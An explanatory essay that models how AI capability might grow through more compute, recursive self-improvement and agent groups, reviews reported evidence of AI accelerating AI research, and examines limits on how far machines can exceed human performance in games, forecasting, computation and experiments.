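| Faster thinking | More reasoning in the same time | Raises it if longer thought improves the answer |
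| Faster reading and writing | Taking in several books in seconds | Raises it if the task needs more reading than a person could do |
| Larger working memory | Holding a whole software project in mind | Raises it if many parts of the task interact |
| Exact copying | Starting any number of identical workers | Mostly just adds workers |
| Shared experience | Each copy learns from what all the copies did | Raises it if the system can keep learning |
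| Moving between computers | Upgrades, pauses and backups | None by itself |

A thousand copies of a translation program can translate a thousand documents at once, but none of the translations will be any better. Copies can raise depth when answers are easy to check. If one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies solves it is

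$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

In practice, attempts by identical copies of a model aren't fully independent, because the copies have the same blind spots. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, running more copies won't help.

Shared experience could matter much more. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day and pooled what they learned, every copy would gain about 27 years of experience from that one day. Today's models can't do this well because they lack continual learning. Genewein and colleagues also warn that records of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them. For example, a hospital's files might show that a doctor ordered a scan, but not what made her suspicious.

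*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) suggests that an AI can also gain depth by working directly with kinds of data that people don't understand natively, as AlphaFold does with proteins. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would keep current methods, broadly interpreted, at human level. They present this as a planning assumption, and failing to see an obstacle is only modest evidence that there isn't one.

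Fast input and output might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and communicate so little compared with what they can process. A machine without this limit might never need to form them. But models trained on human writing already use many human abstractions, so they may get much of the benefit anyway.

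### Ten billion times more effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates from the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Rounding this down to 10 a year gives a factor of ten billion over a decade. For each copy of an AI that the world can run today, it could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Modest changes to the yearly rates make an enormous difference over ten years, as the unrounded figures show.

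| Assumption | Growth a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three rates hold | 11.25-fold | About 32 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6-fold a year, a more recent estimate | 22.5-fold | About 33 trillion |
| Spending stops growing after five years | 11.25-fold, then 4.5-fold | About 330 million |
| Spending stops growing now | 4.5-fold | About 3.4 million |

Growth in spending is the trend least likely to last. An industry that spends $100 billion a year on hardware and increases that 2.5-fold every year would be spending more than the world's entire current output by the eighth year. That would be possible only if AI made the economy much larger. The ten-billion figure is therefore better read as an extrapolation of the past decade's trends than as a forecast. Even the lowest figure in the table, though, means getting over three million times as much out of the same budget.

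Other problems could slow progress. Large models run on thousands of chips at once, and moving data between the chips can take longer than the calculations. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will run out of new high-quality text for training later this decade. Models can generate more text, but repeatedly training on it without filtering can make them worse. A more promising approach is to have a model use more computation on each problem, then train the next model on its best answers, much as AlphaZero learned from moves that its search had found.

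Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that developers are running out of independent checks on whether their data are true. More computing power can help developers use these checks better but can't supply them. They also point out that small errors compound quickly. If an AI agent buying supplies has a 90% chance of success at each of six steps, it completes the purchase only 53% of the time.

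This calculation assumes that the agent never retries. If it could repeat each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would complete 94% of purchases. Ding and Wang conclude that commercial marketplaces are an especially good training ground because payments and deliveries show clearly whether a purchase succeeded. They have an interest in that conclusion, since they work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces. But their general point is sound, and it fits the pattern of AI doing best where answers are easy to check.

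### From computing power to capability

More effective compute adds depth only if it improves performance, and nobody knows how much it will. Suppose effective compute $C$ grows tenfold a year and a system starts with a capability of 100 points. The table compares logarithmic growth, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, with proportional growth and a case in between.

| Year | Effective compute | Logarithmic: $100 + 10\log_{10} C$ | In between: $100\,C^{0.1}$ | Proportional: $100\,C$ |
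|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 130 | 200 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 150 | 316 | 10 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 200 | 1,000 | 1 trillion |

The same ten years of growth in compute could double a system's capability or multiply it ten billion times. Recent AI progress fits both extremes, depending on the measure. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, nearly in proportion to effective compute. Epoch's index has gained a fairly steady 14 points a year, which fits logarithmic growth. Both series cover much the same models, so part of the disagreement about diminishing returns is about which units to use.

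How much extra computing power helps depends on the task. If each extra item in a planning problem doubles the number of combinations to check, a computer ten billion times as powerful could handle only about 33 more items by brute force, because $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. At the other extreme, a system with ten times the computing power can read ten times as many legal documents.

Genewein and colleagues stress that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic field, including chess. Breakthroughs come from better ways to search, such as rules of thumb that eliminate most possibilities in advance. A good new rule might let a system handle hundreds more items in the planning problem without any new hardware, so forecasts based only on computing power can miss the largest gains.

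### New methods

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach of training a large model on human-made data, refining it and then freezing its weights isn't enough for AGI. Many researchers are working on additions to it, such as continual learning and more reliable planning. A completely different approach might use hardware that works more like neurons, or models that learn mainly by acting instead of predicting text.

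A method that needed much less data could deepen machine intelligence in areas where data are scarce, such as rare diseases. But it is nearly impossible to predict when anyone will invent one, whereas the other routes have some measurements to extrapolate from.

New methods may be necessary because of what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Coauthor Alexander Lerchner suggests that systems trained on human concepts may be able to recombine those concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. The paper gives the example of a modern model trained only on science from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

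Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, and it isn't clear that failure would set machines apart from people. No individual human got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. That took many people centuries of work, with new instruments and experiments. AlphaZero also shows that a system can go beyond human knowledge when it learns by acting, at least in a game whose rules it knows. The barrier is more plausible in sciences where new concepts have to be tested by physical experiment, because an AI can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

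### Large groups of agents

A research institute can solve problems that no single member could, and a large group of AI agents might do the same. Genewein and colleagues expect such groups to have some advantages over human organisations. The agents could exchange far more information than people can, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

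How much a larger group helps depends on how well the work divides. If a fraction $s$ of a project has to happen in sequence and $n$ agents share the rest equally, the project gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If 10% of a task must be done in sequence, 1,000 agents finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can finish it 10 times as fast. OpenAI's reported use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem was presumably worthwhile because mathematicians can explore many approaches to a proof at once.

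Human groups also gain from specialisation, because members know different things. Groups of AI agents are often copies of one model with different instructions, so their gains come mostly from working in parallel. No one knows yet whether a group of nearly identical agents can be much smarter than any one of them. If it can't, adding agents would produce much more work at roughly the same depth.

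### A growth model for recursive improvement

Recursive improvement could speed up all the other routes. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to build a smarter one, which would then build a smarter one still. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the key question as how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. Progress speeds up if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but slows down if improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

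Genewein and colleagues describe three forms of the loop. AI systems could write better code and designs for their successors, produce better training data, or divide work more efficiently and use the resources they save for further improvement. Weak versions of the first two probably exist already, since AI helps write research code and some models train on other models' output.

A standard equation from the economics of research shows when the loop would accelerate. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given computer can do with it. If $g$ is the growth rate of $A$ and $L$ is the research input, then, in suitable units,

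$$g = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra research input helps. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the input doubles the growth rate, but the true value is probably lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. At $\beta = 0.5$, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same input.

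Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting $A$ for $L$ gives

$$g = A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $g$ is constant and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. The table compares this case with one case on each side of it, using an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

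| Doubling of the software level | $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = \beta$ | $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

When $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, $g$ rises as $A^{0.3}$, so each doubling takes about 81% as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months, which is what a singularity means mathematically. With the two exponents swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so software keeps improving forever but more and more slowly.

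No real system grows to infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve long before that, though nobody knows where it would flatten. Growth can be faster than exponential for a while without continuing forever, although a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) rules it out because the growth rate can't literally become infinite. The post also points out that exponential growth needn't be explosive, since a savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially. That account would take 70 years to double, whereas in the first column of the table software improves about a thousandfold in under five years.

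### How quickly research gets harder

The outcome depends mostly on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from computer chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that maintaining Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

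This sounds like bad news for recursive improvement, but the growth model suggests otherwise. For the growth rate to stay constant, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{doublings of } A}{\text{doublings of } L}$$

An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years over roughly four decades, it doubled about 20 times. That is nearly 5 doublings of density for each doubling of researchers, even though chip research got much harder, and it is far above the ratio of 1 that separates acceleration from slowdown. The ratio may well be lower for software, and the calculation leaves out the better tools that chip researchers acquired. Still, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

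Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to AI software for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that past returns to algorithm research may be high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. Their argument relies on data from human research, so it also assumes that returns won't fall sharply as software improves far beyond today's level.

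Genewein and colleagues argue more simply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, while training 18 times as many people would take far longer. They acknowledge that this estimate includes growth in spending. With constant spending, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and the same increase would take almost two years, which is still very short compared with four decades.

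In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this will lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. He distinguishes a runaway loop, which would need accelerating returns, from gains in human researchers' productivity and growing AI autonomy, which can both come with diminishing returns. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself.

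Part of Naam's evidence is how often AI still needs help. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. At that rate, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row 22% of the time. This is good evidence that AI research wasn't close to full automation in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about returns after automation, because a system's reliability today has little to do with how much harder research will get later.

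### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep improving itself quickly enough, for long enough, to become far more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided correspondingly strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process can't go faster than the steps that nobody has sped up. Huge increases in computing power have also tended to produce much smaller gains in performance. (He mentions physical limits as well, but those apply to any system, however it improves.)

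Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. One reply is that superintelligence may not require growth to last very long. If a thousandfold improvement in software were enough, the loop would need about ten doublings and could then stop. Thorstad could fairly answer that nobody knows whether a thousandfold improvement would be enough.

His point about small gains from large increases in computing power is weaker than it looks. Suppose capability grows only with the logarithm of the software level $A$, so each doubling of $A$ adds the same number of points. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the doublings come faster and faster, so capability still accelerates.

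The calculation for chips partly answers the objection about ideas, although what holds for chips may not hold for software. His point about slow steps is the hardest to answer, because AI research needs more than thought.

### Anthropic's evidence of a speed-up

Anthropic has published more about recursive improvement than its rivals, partly through its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that, by this index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

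The index measures shares of work rather than speed. Suppose the 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time, Claude now did it instantly, and everything else stayed the same. Research would be $1/(1-0.26)$, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work people and Claude do together.

Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires AI capabilities to be advancing, or look set to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version was worded with less certainty.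 Its central estimate was just below twofold, and METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

That conclusion lasted about three months. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on its current models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model probably hasn't met the threshold.

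METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The 1.4 figure fits Naam's argument that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for that figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted.

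A twofold speed-up also isn't enough to show that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. In Rodriguez's account, the trend line for Anthropic's scores suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. That looks more like a single step to a faster, steady pace than growth that keeps accelerating. But Mowshowitz lists estimates that kept rising in the autumn, from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9, the last after METR included newer internal models. One year of data is too little to tell which description is right. Several more years of shrinking doubling times, with steady growth in staff and computing power, would be much better evidence for a self-accelerating loop.

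### Experiments and other slow steps

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. AI capabilities depend on both better software and more training compute. If only software progress speeds up, it has to do so by more than a factor of 2, and she suggests about 2.5 to 3. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use give a similar answer of about 3.2:

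$$\frac{2\ln 11.25 - \ln 3.75}{\ln 3} \approx 3.2$$

Here 3.75 is the yearly growth in computing power from better chips and higher spending, and 3 is the normal yearly growth from better algorithms.

Software progress depends in turn on both labour and the computing power needed for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3, which implies a labour speed-up of 4 to 9. She then raises this to about 10, because several months of faster research have already used up many of the easier ideas. She compares this to every researcher getting ten days of work done for each day that passes in the outside world.

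The square root is an unmeasured assumption, chosen for convenience. If labour mattered half as much as experiment compute, the same range would imply a speed-up of 8 to 27. Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported, but METR gave little weight to those reports.

Her assumption has an important consequence for the growth model. If better software adds AI researchers but the computing power for experiments stays the same, research input grows only as $A^{1/2}$, and

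$$g = A^{\lambda/2 - \beta}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the exponent is now -0.1, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The case that reached a singularity in 64 months now slows gradually. Acceleration requires $\lambda/\beta$ to be greater than 2 instead of 1. The ratio of nearly 5 for chips would still be high enough, but the 1.6 in this example wouldn't.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. More efficient software means many experiments need less computing power, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at increasingly large scales. Better chips take even longer to develop, because companies have to build and equip factories to make them.

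Evaluation could be a bottleneck as well as experiments, because recursive improvement needs a way to tell whether a new system is really better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall the loop or even make systems worse. People can check a proof or the speed of a program, but they have no comparable test for general intelligence, especially once a system knows more than its examiners. A loop that relied on tests that are easy to run might produce AI that improved at little besides those tests.

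Marcus made a related criticism in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* (June 2026), arguing that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control and that AGI would require new ideas. METR later found that Anthropic's models had improved faster across a range of benchmarks, which makes "only faster coding" hard to defend. But those benchmarks consist mostly of well-defined tasks, and METR found that people still direct the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

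In an interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, the economist Tamay Besiroglu rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, comparing the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. His comparison works well for the economy as a whole, where AI will depend on many things that change slowly. It applies less to AI research, most of which happens on computers inside a few companies.

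METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But according to Infobae, METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't use it to estimate how strongly experiments limit the loop.

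## How much room there is above human performance

How far a machine can surpass people depends on the task as well as on the machine. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could never do better than draw with the child. A task's ceiling is the best performance any system could achieve. Mathematicians have proved where the ceiling is for a few games. For nearly everything else, people have to estimate it from limits such as chance, hard computation, missing data or slow experiments.

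### Games with a known ceiling

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved draughts by proving that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Draughts has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. The team calculated the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. They could skip most other positions, because a proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

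The best human checkers player was close to perfect play. In 1992 Marion Tinsley played 39 games against the checkers program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. If a perfect program beat a player like him in 5% of games and drew the rest, it would score 52.5%, an Elo lead of only 17 points. In chess, the best engines are probably hundreds of points ahead of the best human.

Nobody has solved chess, which has roughly $10^{24}$ times as many positions as draughts. But computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. No grandmaster could find these wins, so people fall well short of perfect play even with few pieces on the board.

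Most experts think that perfect chess also ends in a draw. If they are right, ratings become compressed near the ceiling. Suppose a perfect player beats an engine in a share $w$ of their games and draws the rest. Its expected score is $(1+w)/2$, and its Elo lead is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

| Games the engine loses to a perfect player | Perfect player's lead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 points |
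| 28% (Stockfish 8's losses to AlphaZero) | 100 points |
| 10% | 35 points |
| 1% | 3.5 points |

An engine that reduced its loss rate from 10% to 1% would make a tenth as many game-losing mistakes but gain only about 31 rating points. Part of the slowdown in engine ratings since 2020 may therefore come from engines approaching the ceiling. Pohl's lopsided openings partly avoid the problem by making draws less common.

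The ceiling also depends on the opponent. A player who never makes a losing move still draws against an opponent who doesn't make one either. Against people, a program could win more often by choosing moves that lead to positions they find confusing, even if those moves are no better in theory.

### Noise and chaos

Chance limits many tasks more severely than any rule of a game. Suppose the better of two tennis players wins 60% of their matches, and nothing anyone can measure beforehand shows which ones. The best possible forecast is 60% every time, and its expected Brier score is

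$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

That is only 0.01 better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Weather follows physical laws, but it is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome completely. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless after five doublings, when the error is 32 times its starting size, then the useful range is 10 days. Better instruments extend that range very slowly, because halving the starting error adds only two days.

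| Error in the starting measurements | Useful range of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's error | 10 days |
| One half | 12 days |
| One tenth | 17 days |
| One thousandth | 30 days |
| One millionth | 50 days |

These are round numbers for illustration, and real forecasts are probably harder to extend than they suggest. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect", argued that errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. If the first halving of the error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one, the next by half a day and so on, even endless improvement adds only four days in total. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes his conclusion that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

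A superintelligence could still improve forecasts within the range, and it could accurately estimate the odds of a wet summer without knowing which days will be wet. In politics and war, it would also face rivals with their own AI. According to Lawfare, those systems will probably intensify the competition to predict what others will do, which makes a settled, reliable picture of the future less likely.

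### Problems that are hard to compute

A driver planning a round trip through 20 towns has about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible routes. Finding the shortest one is an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that any method that can solve every such problem exactly will need explosively more time as the problem gets larger, however intelligent the solver is.

But the limit applies to the worst case, and real problems often have structure that makes them easier to solve. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip design and proved that it was the shortest. People who don't need a proof can usually get within a few percent of the best route with far less computation. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence won't be able to play provably perfect chess, but that this may hardly matter because very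 strong play requires so much less computing power.

To rule out a useful capability, theorists would have to show that a problem has no good approximate solution either. Genewein and colleagues note that much less is known about this. For many problems, researchers may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding one and running it.

Approximation doesn't help in breaking encryption, because a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong one. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a computer that tested $10^{18}$ per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Attackers usually get in by finding a bug in the software or tricking someone, and a superintelligence could be much better at both.

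Even the worst-case limits depend on conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. If a refutation holds up, some problems are easier than most computer scientists assumed.

### AIXI as an upper bound

AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, gives an upper bound on general intelligence. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could generate them. It then repeats three steps:

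1. Consider every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. Update the weights to favour the programs that predicted the latest observations best.
3. Take the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs by weight.

The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because step 3 already counts the later reward that trying something unfamiliar is likely to bring.

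AIXI is optimal only on average over all computable environments. A specialised program may beat it at a particular task, just as a chess engine would beat a brilliant newcomer still working out the rules. As the range of tasks gets broader, AIXI eventually does better, provided it gets all the data used to train the specialised program.

Nobody can build AIXI because, like the Legg-Hutter score, it involves infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits alone. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. AIXI in its original form also treats itself as separate from its environment, so it can't reason about a world that contains agents like itself. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to such worlds.

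The theory is most informative about learning from limited data. For example, a simpler agent might only predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. A fixed rule generates the string, and the shortest program for that rule has $n$ bits.

The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, and the true program has a weight of $2^{-n}$. The agent predicts whichever digit has more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards at least half the remaining weight, so after $m$ mistakes at most $2^{-m}$ is left. The true program is never wrong and its weight always remains, so

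$$2^{-n} \le 2^{-m} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad m \le n$$

If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the string has a billion digits. An ideal learner can therefore learn a simple rule from very little data, but it still needs some. If two rules fit all the data so far but give different predictions about what comes next, even an ideal learner can only favor the simpler one until more data arrives.

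### Limits set by the world

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, and unlimited speed or storage in a finite space |
| Real time | Knowing how an experiment ends before it does, unless a simulation is accurate enough |
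| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly, and some arrangements of matter altogether |
| Ignorance | Perfect prediction or control based on incomplete or imprecise measurements |
| Complexity theory | Always finding exact answers to the hardest computing problems in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | A method that settles every mathematical question or can tell whether any given program will stop |

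Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the table doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. The physical limits on computing are a long way off. Shah and colleagues cite one calculation that physics must end Moore's law by about 2250, and a looser one that allows 600 years. Over the next few decades, time, physical work and ignorance will probably matter much more than these limits.

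Medical trials run into all three. Suppose a drug reduces the five-year risk of a heart attack from 10% to 9%. A standard trial needs about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and has to follow them for five years. If the effect were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many people. A superintelligence might design a better drug, choose patients at higher risk or find an early warning sign in their blood. But it couldn't get the same information from 100 ordinary patients, however well it analysed the data.

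Genewein and colleagues call the need to check new ideas against reality the "embodied bottleneck". Running experiments in parallel eases this bottleneck only if the experiments are independent. A laboratory with 1,000 benches can do 1,000 separate one-day tests in a day, but if each test depends on the result of the one before, the same 1,000 tests still take almost three years.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in slides for a World Bank conference that AI now has to learn by doing. He points out that self-driving cars took decades.

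AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure without a new laboratory measurement, but only because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. In fields without such a stock of results, someone has to collect the data before a model can learn to make similar predictions.

### The case for low ceilings

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that chess is unusual because human limitations leave a machine so much room to do better in few real-world tasks. In many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, so trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

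"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

By the summer of 2026, the forecasting prediction looked less likely to hold, but it hadn't failed. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI forecasters at about 31 points on a skill scale and the top professionals at about 36, and projected that AI would catch up in about six months. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines results from the forecasting site Metaculus with other analyses, also puts professionals ahead of AI, and finds that AI is nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of the site's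 users.

Claims that AI has already caught up rest on evidence that is hard to interpret. On some questions in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it may have largely copied them. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters and so has an interest in the outcome, but the correlation figure comes from the institute.

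According to *The copier line*, no human or AI on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price they were given by 11 August 2026. In a separate Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system performed as well as the market. Good Judgment notes that the system's explanation of one forecast mentioned relying heavily on market information.

AI has a clearer lead in the neighbouring field of business forecasting. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, reports on a study in which AI was better than people at predicting which new businesses would succeed. This is evidence against a low ceiling for business judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics.

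Even if AI matched the best humans, that wouldn't show how much further it could improve. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because the outcomes people care about are mostly like sports results, where a simple rule does nearly as well as anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a poor guide. Skilled sports forecasts improve on always answering 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professionals on Metaculus, where many questions are about geopolitics, improve on that baseline by 0.13.

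If the baseline is 0.25 in both cases, the professionals on Metaculus score 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that is due to chance. If chance accounts for 0.10, a perfect forecaster would beat them by only 0.02, about the same as superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in 2025. If chance accounts for 0.04, the lead would be 0.08. The best test will be whether AI scores level off soon after passing the professionals or keep improving.

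The persuasion results are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded both debate champions and professional fundraisers. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the evidence comes from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. He adds that people could match the AI if the researchers placed artificial constraints on it, so its lead depends on how the contest is set up. But in ordinary text conversations, it was clearly possible to be more persuasive than the experts.

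Still, these experiments didn't quite test the original prediction, because people who give to charity lose money but may be glad they gave. A direct test would have to persuade people to do something they would regret, such as giving their savings to a swindler, and no ethics board would allow that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the two predictions have already been falsified or soon will be. That claim seems premature for forecasting and only partly right for persuasion.

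Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent defence of their thesis doesn't depend on either prediction. A guide on their website, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes the core of the thesis as a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, separate from any specific impact. In May 2026, they answered the journalist Derek Thompson there by distinguishing economic effects from misuse (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They expect economic effects to be slow because companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

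All of this could be true even if AI became vastly better than people at forecasting. The argument is about how quickly society will use or withstand greater depth, not how much depth is possible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI progress has strict speed limits and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

### Whether human ability is a natural limit

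Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that AI won't stop at human level, partly because they see no obstacle to going further. They also argue that machines have already surpassed people at several tasks and are becoming more general, so they should surpass people at more. Many superhuman systems also work very differently from people, which, they add, makes human limits less likely to apply.

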